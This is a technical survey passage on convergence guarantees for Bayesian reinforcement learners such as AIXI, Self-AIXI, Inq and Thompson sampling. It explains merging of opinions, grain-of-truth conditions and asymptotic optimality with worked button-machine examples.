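# Convergence guarantees for Bayesian reinforcement learners that model themselves

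## Bayesian agents and the problem of predicting oneself

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A Bayesian reinforcement learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world it might be in and gives each a prior probability. It updates those probabilities as evidence comes in and picks the actions it expects to earn the most reward on average across the list. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the extreme case, because its list covers every world that a computer program could simulate. Nobody can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a standard of comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as the upper limit of a formal measure of machine intelligence. That measure is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight given to simpler ones.

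A convergence guarantee for a Bayesian agent is a theorem that its predictions or its behaviour become good in the long run. The classical guarantees apply to an agent that stands outside the world it predicts. Since 2023, several groups have studied agents that also predict their own actions. The central assumption of the classical theorems is much harder to meet for these agents.

### Histories, policies and values

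Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the sequence of actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ of each next action after a history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e \mid h, a)$ of each next percept after a history and an action. The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment and $\nu$ for any other. A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history:

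$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})\,\nu(e_i \mid h_{<i}, a_i).$$

This setting is far more general than the usual one in reinforcement learning, where the next percept depends only on the last percept and action. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) lets the next percept depend on the entire past and allows traps from which the agent can never recover.

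Future rewards count for less than present ones. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from step $t$ is

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots),$$

and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps it between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 1/2$, half the weight falls on the next reward and a quarter on the one after; less than a thousandth remains after ten steps.

The value $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$ is the expected return from history $h$ when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\nu$. The action-value $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The Bellman equations, here in the notation of Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, tie the two together:

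$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a),$$

$$Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a) = \sum_e \nu(e \mid h,a)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma V^{\pi}_{\nu}(hae)\big].$$

An asterisk, as in $V^{*}_{\nu}$, marks the value of the best policy for that environment.

A machine has two buttons. The safe button always gives a reward of 0.5, and the risky button gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Let $\gamma = 1/2$. The policy that always presses the safe button has value 0.5. Under that policy, the action-value of the risky button is $\tfrac12 \times 0.8 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5 = 0.65$, because the policy returns to the safe button after one risky press. The best policy always presses the risky button and has value 0.8. Deviating once therefore gains 0.15, while switching permanently gains 0.30. This difference is easy to miss when reading the theorems, because $Q^{\pi}$ varies only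 the next action.

### Planning against a mixture

Now suppose the agent does not know which of two machines it has. They differ only in the risky button, which pays with probability 0.8 on one and 0.3 on the other. The agent gives the 80% machine a prior weight of 0.1 and the 30% machine a weight of 0.9.

The environment mixture $\xi$ is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, with the current weights:

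$$\xi(e \mid h,a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid h,a).$$

After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that percept and divides by the probability the mixture gave:

$$w(\nu \mid hae) = w(\nu \mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e \mid h,a)}{\xi(e \mid h,a)}.$$

Before any press, the mixture gives the risky button a $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.35$ chance of paying. If it pays, the weight of the 80% machine rises from 0.1 to $0.08/0.35$, or about 0.23. Pressing a button does not by itself change the weights or teach the agent anything about the world, because each environment assigns probabilities only to percepts, given the action.

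The value of a fixed policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. The optimal value in the mixture can be lower than the weighted average of the optimal values in those environments. The best policy for each machine earns 0.8 on one and 0.5 on the other, which averages to 0.53 under the prior, but an agent could earn that much only if it knew from the start which machine it had. Leike proves the general inequality, $V^{*}_{\xi}(h) \le \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,V^{*}_{\nu}(h)$.

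AIXI is the policy that plans optimally against a mixture of this kind when the list covers all computable environments. Its weights come from the universal prior, which gives each environment a weight proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore get much more weight than complex ones, though every environment on the list gets some. The lengths depend on the programming language, and Leike shows that an unlucky choice of language can ruin AIXI's behaviour.

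### When a mixture learns the truth

For a Bayesian agent to learn, its mixture must not rule out what actually happens. The standard way to make this precise is dominance. The mixture dominates the true process if there is a constant $c > 0$ such that

$$\xi^{\pi}(h) \ge c\,\mu^{\pi}(h) \quad \text{for every finite history } h.$$

The same $c$ has to work for all histories, however long. A mixture with the true environment on its list meets this condition. Its average includes the term $w(\mu)\,\mu^{\pi}(h)$ and no other term is negative, so $c = w(\mu)$ works. In the two-button example, $c$ is 0.1 if the agent has the 80% machine.

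We also need a measure of how far apart two predictions are. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. The event can concern the whole infinite future, such as "in the long run the risky button gives a reward on 80% of presses".

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central result, the merging-of-opinions theorem, in 1962. If the mixture dominates the true process, then the total variation distance between their predictions of the entire future, given the history so far, tends to zero with probability 1 under the true process. The theorem does not require the world to be stationary or to repeat itself in any way.

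Suppose the machine is in fact the 80% one, that the agent presses the risky button every time, and that payouts arrive at about the expected rate:

| Presses | Payouts | Weight on the 80% machine | Predicted chance of a payout next | Distance over the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.350 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.229 | 0.414 | 0.771 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.616 | 0.608 | 0.384 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.959 | 0.779 | 0.041 |
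| 20 | 16 | 0.9998 | 0.7999 | 0.0002 |

The last column is the weight still on the wrong machine. The two machines have different long-run frequencies, so over an infinite future all of that weight counts as error. Over a single press, the error is half as large.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a modern proof. Let $Z$ be the probability that the true process gives to the history so far, divided by the probability that the mixture gives to it. Under the mixture, $Z$ is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, and a martingale that never goes negative converges. The total variation distance equals the expected size of $Z$'s remaining move, divided by twice its present value. The expected move shrinks to zero while $Z$ converges to a positive number under the true process, so the quotient goes to zero. In the example, $Z$ starts at 1 and climbs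 towards 10, the maximum allowed by the prior weight of 0.1. After ten presses it is about 9.6.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but dominance does, in a sense. Leike shows that the mixture's total expected error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, never exceeds $\log_2(1/c)$ bits, however long the agent runs. For the two machines, this bound is about 3.3 bits.

Blackwell and Dubins needed only absolute continuity, a weaker condition than dominance. It requires that any event to which the mixture gives probability zero also has true probability zero. Leike illustrates the difference with a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tail and is fair from then on. On a run of $t$ heads, a predictor that assumes a fair coin throughout gives only $(3/4)^t$ of the true probability, so dominance fails for every constant $c$. But with probability 1 a tail eventually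 comes, and the predictor is right from then on, so absolute continuity still holds. QuantEcon uses "dominates" for absolute continuity, so anyone comparing two theorems has to check which condition each one assumes.

Even the weaker condition is easy to fail, and the failure may not be obvious. QuantEcon simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads with a fixed probability of 0.65. One starts out expecting heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%. After 600 flips, the distance between their forecasts has dropped from 0.99 to 0.23. The theorem does not cover this run, because each observer spreads the prior smoothly over all possible biases and so gives probability zero to the frequency of heads tending to exactly 0.65, which is certain to happen. Measured over the whole infinite future, each observer's distance from the true distribution stays at 1, even as the forecast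 of the next flip becomes excellent. The two observers approach each other for a different reason, a theorem about the shape of posterior distributions. A prior that gives positive weight to every hypothesis on a countable list avoids the problem when the true hypothesis is on the list. The universal mixture merges with every computable process but not with a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number, though Leike shows that its short-range predictions still become accurate on all but a vanishing share of steps.

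### Only the path actually taken

The theorem compares $\xi^{\pi}$ with $\mu^{\pi}$, and the policy is the same on both sides. What merges is the agent's forecast of the histories that its own behaviour produces. Since a value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, an error in value can never exceed the total variation distance, and this gives what Leike calls on-policy value convergence:

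$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1 under } \mu^{\pi}.$$

In the table, after ten presses the agent values its own policy at 0.779, and the true figure is 0.8.

In that example, we stipulated that the agent pressed the risky button. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior and $\gamma = 1/2$ would press the safe one. A risky press has an expected immediate reward of 0.35, and afterwards the agent can expect at most 0.53, the unreachable average from before. The action-value of the risky button is therefore at most $\tfrac12 \times 0.35 + \tfrac12 \times 0.53 = 0.44$, while the safe button gives 0.5. Both machines make the same prediction for the safe button, so the percept carries no information and the weights stay at 0.1 and 0.9. The agent therefore faces the same choice at every later step and always presses the safe button.

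If the machine is the 80% one, this agent's predictions are perfect. The total variation distance along its path is zero from the first step, dominance holds throughout, and the theorem applies. But the agent earns 0.5 and never learns that it could have earned 0.8.

Statements about histories that the agent's own behaviour produces are on-policy. Statements about histories that follow actions it does not take are off-policy. Dominance guarantees accurate on-policy prediction but not accurate off-policy prediction. A Bayesian agent experiments when the experiment looks worthwhile under its own mixture. With $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the agent with these same weights would test the risky button, since a few poor presses would matter little over a long future. But Leike notes that in general classes of environments this does not lead to complete exploration. A theorem that concludes that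 the agent behaves optimally must therefore get its off-policy information from exploration or from an extra assumption.

### Why self-prediction closes a loop

AIXI never has to predict its own actions, because its hypotheses take those actions as input and predict the percepts that follow. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) calls such an agent dualistic and compares it to someone playing a video game, who can consider every possible game without having to think about the player. This works as long as nothing in the environment depends on how the agent reasons, but it fails when the environment contains a copy of the agent or another agent that is predicting it.

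The obstacle is computability. The environments on AIXI's list are lower semicomputable, which means that for each probability, a program can produce rising estimates that approach it from below, but with no bound on how far off they are. The mixture $\xi$ is also lower semicomputable, so it is on the list too. AIXI's policy is not, because choosing the best action requires determining which of two values is larger, and estimates that may still rise do not settle that. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves the stronger result that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a sequence of guesses at its policy that eventually converges to the right answer. The paper also constructs a limit-computable agent whose value is within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of optimal, but limit computability is a looser standard than the lower semicomputability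 of AIXI's hypotheses.

AIXI's hypothesis class therefore does not include a world that contains a second AIXI. Such a world $\mu$ has no prior weight $w(\mu)$, so the argument that gave $c = w(\mu)$ fails and the merging theorem does not apply.

Adding the missing behaviour to an agent's list of hypotheses can fail because the addition may change what the agent does. For example, an agent might predict its own button presses with just two hypotheses, "always safe" and "always risky". If it tries the risky button a few times and then gives up, its behaviour refutes both. Its designer could add "try a few times, then give up" as a third hypothesis, but the agent would then forecast its own future differently. If it plans with that forecast, its action-values change and its behaviour may change too, perhaps to something that is again not on the list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*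 (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for two agents that predict each other. When one agent adds the other's policy to its list, its own best policy may change, perhaps to one that is missing from the other agent's list. The solution is a list that is already rich enough to contain the agents that plan with it.

The missing condition is called a grain of truth. The agent's mixture must dominate the true process, including the agent's own behaviour wherever the agent predicts it. Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), found a large class that satisfies this condition using reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

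Researchers have since built self-predicting agents in three ways. Self-AIXI keeps separate models of itself and the world. In the formulation given in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), a policy mixture $\zeta$ predicts the agent's actions, an environment mixture $\xi$ predicts the percepts, and the agent uses the two together instead of planning. Meulemans and colleagues use one joint mixture $\rho$ over whole sequences of actions and percepts, so the agent can treat its own actions as evidence about the world. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has no model of the world and directly predicts the return that will follow each action, which depends on the agent's own later actions.

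## Choosing what the agent should converge to

The agent that always presses the safe button cannot do better according to its own mixture, but it could do better on the 80% machine it actually has. Anyone who wants to prove that a Bayesian agent comes to behave well has to choose whether to judge it by its mixture or by its actual environment, and also has to choose the histories on which it must do well.

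### Optimality against the agent's own mixture

A policy is Bayes-optimal when $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) = V^{*}_{\xi}(h)$ for every history $h$. AIXI has this property by definition, from the first step and even on histories it would never produce. But the prior determines both the agent's behaviour and the standard for judging it, so with a bad prior almost any behaviour can count as Bayes-optimal.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed the extreme case, which they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, they add one environment with a large weight to an ordinary universal mixture. This environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The new mixture still gives positive weight to every computable environment,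 so it is a legitimate prior for AIXI.

A number $\varepsilon$ controls how much weight the ordinary mixture keeps. Along $\pi$, the extra environment has weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the ordinary mixture has $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Let $\pi$ be "always press the safe button" and let $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so that the weights are 10/11 and 1/11. Suppose the ordinary mixture is all but certain that the risky button pays 1 every time. The safe button is worth 0.5 under both parts of the mixture. The risky button is worth at most

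$$\tfrac{10}{11} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{11} \times 1 \approx 0.09.$$

AIXI presses the safe button. The payout fits both parts equally well, so the weights do not change and AIXI keeps pressing the button. It would stop only if it came to expect less than about 0.09 from it.

Leike applies the construction to a task in which the agent earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. Given a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. In this task, only an agent that considers nothing beyond the next reward escapes the problem, because later punishment cannot deter it. The prior does not require a very unusual programming language, because with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a program written for the original language needs only about four extra bits to run in the dogmatic one.

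Pareto optimality does not depend on a prior, but it is too weak to serve as the convergence target. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike proves that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy some environment rewards what it does and punishes the alternative.

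### Optimality in the true environment

The other comparison uses the true environment $\mu$. Call the difference

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$$

the global gap: it is what the policy loses, from its present position, against the best policy overall. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if the global gap tends to zero whichever member of the class is the true one. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak form, and later work added others.

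| Target | What must happen in every environment of the class | What it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap tends to zero with probability 1 | Only finitely many mistakes above any fixed size |
| In mean | The expected gap tends to zero | Endless large mistakes, if their probability tends to zero |
| Weak | The average gap over the first $t$ steps tends to zero with probability 1 | Endless large mistakes, if their share of the time tends to zero |
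| $\varepsilon$-versions | The gap, measured in one of these ways, settles at or below $\varepsilon$ | A permanent loss of up to $\varepsilon$ |

Strong optimality implies the other two exact forms. Neither optimality in mean nor weak optimality implies the other.

All of these targets concern only the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. The optimal value in the formula is also measured from the agent's present position, so past mistakes do not count, however harmful they were.

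Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI can stop exploring too early. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small numerical example. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays nothing until an unknown step $i$, and pays 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never paying and spreads the rest over all possible $i$, with less for later steps. The discount factor is 0.9.

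At the start, trying the second action once and then keeping whichever action is better has a value of 0.5875, so the agent should explore. Now suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability of "never" has risen to 102/103, and any later attempt is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455.$$

The agent can get 0.5 without trying the second action, so it never tries that action again. If the second action starts to give reward at step 1,000, the agent has a global gap of 0.5 from then on.

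A prior that keeps AIXI exploring for longer would delay this but, by Orseau's theorem, no prior prevents it in the class of all computable environments. The proof, as Leike presents it, uses an environment $\mu$ in which one action gives reward 1/2 and exploring leads to a run of zeros that lasts for nearly all of the agent's effective horizon. If AIXI never stopped exploring in $\mu$, its true value at the steps where it explores would tend to zero. By on-policy value convergence, its own estimate of that value would also tend to zero. But the mixture gives $\mu$ a weight of at least $w(\mu)$, and in $\mu$ the agent could get 1/2 by not exploring, so AIXI's estimate can never fall below $w(\mu)/2$. AIXI must therefore stop exploring at some step. Another computable environment matches $\mu$ up to that step and afterwards rewards exploration. AIXI behaves identically in both, so its global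 gap in the second stays at 1/2.

### Why the exploration has to be random

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable, so making a deterministic agent explore more cannot guarantee this kind of optimality. Their proof uses two environments. In the first, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A run of "down" long enough to cover a quarter of the agent's discount weight lowers the policy's value from 1/2 to at most 3/8, so a strongly asymptotically optimal policy must stop making runs of that length after some step $T$. The second environment is the same until $T$, but after that, completing such a run makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. The policy never completes one, so its observations are the same in both environments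 and it earns at most 1/2, while playing "down" throughout is worth at least 3/4.

The gap in the second environment is therefore at least 1/4. The theorem covers only exact optimality, but its proof also shows that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/8. The threshold is 1/8 rather than 1/4 because the first half of the argument works only if a gap of 1/8 is already too large. Using runs that cover a third of the discount weight raises the threshold to 1/6, since they leave a gap of 1/6 in each environment. Raising it to 1/4 would take a different argument.

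The step $T$ exists because the policy is deterministic. A policy that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores less and less but, with probability 1, never stops. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses fading random exploration to build Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including stochastic ones. At each step Inq considers exploratory plans of every length and follows one with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain, up to a cap that shrinks for longer plans. Because its prior contains finite uncertainty, the expected gains and the probability of exploring shrink toward zero. As this happens, Inq becomes able to predict the result of any course of action over any fixed number of steps.

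Inq needs a bounded effective horizon. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry all but a small fraction of the discount weight. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and a fraction of one thousandth, it is always about ten steps. With some other discount functions, it grows as the agent ages. Lattimore and Hutter show that if it grows in proportion to the agent's age, no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, because each round of exploration would have to last about as long as the agent's whole past.

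A computable deterministic policy also cannot reach the weak target, whatever the discount, because an environment can run the policy's program and give a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the program's output. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification of the result shows that stochastic computable policies cannot reach the strong target, so Inq is incomputable too.

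### The self-optimizing property

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter instead asked whether AIXI succeeds in every class of environments where some policy can, since some classes are too varied for any policy to do well in all their environments. A policy is self-optimizing in a class if its global gap tends to zero in every environment of the class on every infinite history, including histories that some other policy produced. This is much more demanding than strong asymptotic optimality.

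Hutter's theorem has a simple premise. Suppose that there are policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ such that the gap of $\pi_t$ at step $t$ tends to zero in every environment of the class. Then the gap of the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^{*}_{\xi}$, where $\xi$ is a mixture over that class, tends to zero as well. With all values taken at $h_{<t}$, the proof rests on two inequalities:

$$w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\big[V^{*}_{\mu} - V^{\pi^{*}_{\xi}}_{\mu}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\big[V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\pi^{*}_{\xi}}_{\nu}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\big[V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\pi_t}_{\nu}\big].$$

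The first inequality holds because no gap is negative. The second holds because $\pi^{*}_{\xi}$ has the highest average value under exactly these weights. By the premise, the right-hand side tends to zero. With probability 1, the weight on the true environment stays above some positive number, so the gap on the left also tends to zero.

The theorem's conclusion holds for a sequence of actions only if its premise holds for that same sequence. Leike reports that Hutter's later wording of the theorem caused great confusion on this point. If a thorough explorer produced the history, the theorem shows that AIXI would act well after taking over. To show that AIXI acts well on its own history, one must establish the premise for the actions AIXI itself takes. Those actions are hard to characterise, so the usual approach is to establish the premise for all action sequences.

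The two-button machine shows how the premise fails. Suppose the agent has only pressed the safe button, so it still cannot tell the two machines apart, and let $\gamma = 1/2$. Pressing the safe button again loses at least 0.15 on the 80% machine, and pressing the risky one loses at least 0.10 on the 30% machine. A policy that randomises between them still loses at least 0.06 on one of the machines. This holds at every step, so no sequence of policies can bring the losses on both machines to zero on that history.

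A growing horizon removes the obstacle, because the fraction of value lost to a fixed number of test presses then shrinks to zero. Hutter uses this to prove that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing for ergodic Markov decision processes, where the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, and some policy visits every state infinitely often. In these environments, a policy can ignore the past, explore from scratch, and still lose almost no value. The horizon grows under the discount weights $1/k^2$, but not under geometric discounting, the usual choice.

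### Thompson sampling and regret

Thompson sampling is a much simpler way to explore. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows that environment's best policy for a block of one effective horizon, and then draws again. In the two-button example, where the 80% machine has a weight of 0.1, the agent spends about one block in ten on the risky button. If it has the 80% machine, a typical block of ten presses makes it nearly certain of that, and it then presses the risky button almost all the time.

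Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment, without any condition on the discount function. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, the actual rewards fall short and that environment loses weight. An environment that predicts too little is harder to rule out, because its best policy may earn exactly what it predicts, as with the safe button. But the true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent keeps drawing it, and the rewards in those blocks are better than the pessimistic environment predicts. The full proof relies on Thompson sampling having a real chance of following the best policy of any environment that keeps some weight, so on-policy merging covers all of these policies at once.

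The result does not extend to the strong target. Leike gives a class of environments in which, for every $k$, one environment unlocks a better reward at step $k$. If the true environment never unlocks it, Thompson sampling keeps checking, though less and less often, and halfway through each check the gap is at least $(\gamma - \gamma^2)/2$, or 1/8 when $\gamma = 1/2$. Leike's theorem is about convergence in mean, and his thesis leaves the weak form open, although Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal.

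Exploring this much can look wasteful by the agent's own standards. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.99, one of a hundred others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over a hundred steps, an agent that stays with the first lever gets 1 less in total than it would by always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about fifty levers before it finds the best one, so it gets about 50 less.

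Regret counts such losses from the beginning and without discounting. After $m$ steps it is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big].$$

Here the best policy $\pi'$ produces its own histories, so the agent's early mistakes count. If regret is sublinear, meaning that $R_m/m$ tends to zero, then the agent's average reward approaches the best possible average. No policy can guarantee this in general. If one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and nothing reveals which is which, then every policy has linear regret in at least one of the two arrangements. But an agent that has gone through the bad door is immediately asymptotically optimal, because its actions no longer affect its reward.

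Leike closes the distance between the two targets with an assumption called recoverability:

$$\sup_{\pi}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^{*}_{\mu}}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\,\Big| \to 0.$$

An environment is recoverable if an agent that has acted as badly as possible up to step $t$ and then switches to the best policy has almost the same prospects as one that followed the best policy all along. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, the expected gap between its performance and the best possible from its present position shrinks to zero. Recoverability makes that position nearly as good as the one the best policy would have reached. The agent therefore does about as well as the best policy over each later stretch of time, so its regret is sublinear. The argument also requires discount weights that stay positive, never increase,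 and give a horizon that grows more slowly than time.

Geometric discounting meets these conditions but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. If a wrong press jams the machine for ten steps and $\gamma = 1/2$, a jam wipes out nearly all of the value however late it comes, so the environment is not recoverable. With a slowly growing horizon, ten lost steps matter less and less over time. Without jams, the two-button machine is recoverable under any discounting, because no press has lasting effects. Sublinear regret does not imply strong optimality or optimality in mean, since an agent that presses a worthless button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has tiny regret but falls well short of the optimal value at each of those steps.

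### Exploring where mistakes are final

Without recoverability, asymptotic optimality can be harmful. Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent stuck in an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal. Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then, under one main assumption about the true environment, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. Since the agent's destruction is one such event, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

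The proof starts with an agent that has carried out some computable plan $n$ times and then gives it up for good. Another computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives the maximum reward forever once the plan is completed again. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment must be optimal in this one too, so it must keep trying the plan forever. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is under 1%.

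The main assumption, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value in the true environment does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1, since the agent might then have nothing better to look for. An event is "accessible" if a recognisable situation recurs forever in which some fixed computable plan would cause the event within a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. For weakly optimal agents, the situation must recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

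The theorem has the most force for agents that treat every computable environment as a real possibility. A designer who can rule out the fanciful environments from the start also removes the agent's reason to try everything. The word "incapacitated" is also partly an interpretation. If engineers fence off the only cliff, the agent can no longer fall, but few people would call it crippled. Cohen and colleagues concede that the label does not fit a chess program, but defend it for advanced agents in the real world, where an agent that cannot destroy itself usually cannot do much at all. On this view, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks less like a defect, and they call it reasonable.

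They also propose that the agent aim to do at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting the mentor choose the action, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, its value at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. The guarantee requires a bounded horizon and a mentor whose policy is among Mentee's hypotheses. The exploration is safe only if the mentor avoids dangerous actions.

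### Matching the target to the purpose

Value under the mixture is the right target for showing that an agent that needs less computation, such as Self-AIXI, does as well as a full planner with the same beliefs, though the result is only as good as the prior. Showing that an agent discovers the truth about actions it would otherwise avoid requires asymptotic optimality in the true environment. Optimality in mean is enough if the aim is a good average reward in a recoverable environment. Strong asymptotic optimality is for cases where even rare late mistakes are unacceptable. An agent that explores at a fixed rate forever, such as the $\varepsilon$-greedy agents of ordinary reinforcement learning, can generally achieve at most an $\varepsilon$-version of optimality. The self-optimizing theorem is most useful for narrow classes of environments in which the agent can recover from any history.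 Where some mistakes are permanent, matching a trusted mentor is a safer goal than optimality.

None of the asymptotic targets limits how long the agent may take to meet it. An agent could waste its first billion steps and still meet them all. Leike would prefer finite-time guarantees, but finds them impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions.

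## Checking that the agent is among its own hypotheses

A convergence guarantee for Self-AIXI needs more than the true environment on a list of environments. The agent also keeps a mixture over policies, and that mixture has to dominate the policy the agent really follows. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the list of policies and $\omega$ the prior weights on them. The list and the weights fix the mixture $\zeta$, the mixture fixes the action-values, and the action-values fix what the agent does:

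$$(\mathcal{P},\omega)\;\longrightarrow\;\zeta\;\longrightarrow\;Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}\;\longrightarrow\;\pi_S.$$

The theorem assumes that $\pi_S$ belongs to $\mathcal{P}$, so the end of this chain has to lie in the list at its start.

No amount of data can show whether $\zeta$ dominates the agent's policy, because dominance has to hold for every history, however long. Suppose that $\zeta$ gave the agent's first thousand actions a probability of $2^{-20}$. The probability might stay near that level forever, or it might start falling again at step 1,001 and go to zero. Dominance therefore has to be proved by construction, which requires defining the class, exhibiting a program in it that carries out the agent's policy, and reading the dominance constant off that program's prior weight. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023), which introduced Self-AIXI, also reports experiments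 in which an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two. Such results do not show whether the class contains the agent's policy.

### Why adding the missing policy is not enough

If the mixture $\xi$ is missing from its own list of environments, it can be added without changing the mixture. Giving it weight $w_0$ and multiplying all the other weights by $1-w_0$ yields $w_0\,\xi + (1-w_0)\,\xi = \xi$. Catt and colleagues suggest doing the same for policies, but the missing policy is $\pi_S$, not the mixture $\zeta$. Adding $\pi_S$ gives a different mixture, $w_0\,\pi_S + (1-w_0)\,\zeta$, and the agent may act differently when using it.

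A machine has two levers, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 1/2$. If the agent pulls left first, it gets a reward of 0.3 at that step and every later one. If it pulls right first, it gets nothing for that pull. Before each later pull, the machine then shows a red or a green light at random, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it pulls left on red or right on green, and otherwise nothing. The agent knows all this. Its list has two policies with equal weight. Both pull right first, and then one always pulls left and the other always pulls right, whatever the light.

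Catt and colleagues define Self-AIXI's action-value as a weighted average over the policies on the list:

$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a) = \sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}} \omega(\pi\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\xi}(h,a).$$

Each policy on the list matches the light half the time, so a first pull on the right lever is worth $\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times 0.5=0.25$. The left lever is worth 0.3, so Self-AIXI pulls left. Neither listed policy does that, so the grain-of-truth condition fails at the first step.

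Suppose we add $\pi_S$ to the list with weight 1/2. It pulls left first, but if it started with the right lever, it would follow the light, so for $\pi_S$ a first pull on the right is worth 0.5. The new average for the right lever is $\tfrac12\times 0.5+\tfrac12\times 0.25=0.375$, which is more than 0.3, so the new agent pulls right and then follows the light. No policy on the longer list does both, so once both colours have appeared, the new mixture gives the agent's actions a probability of zero.

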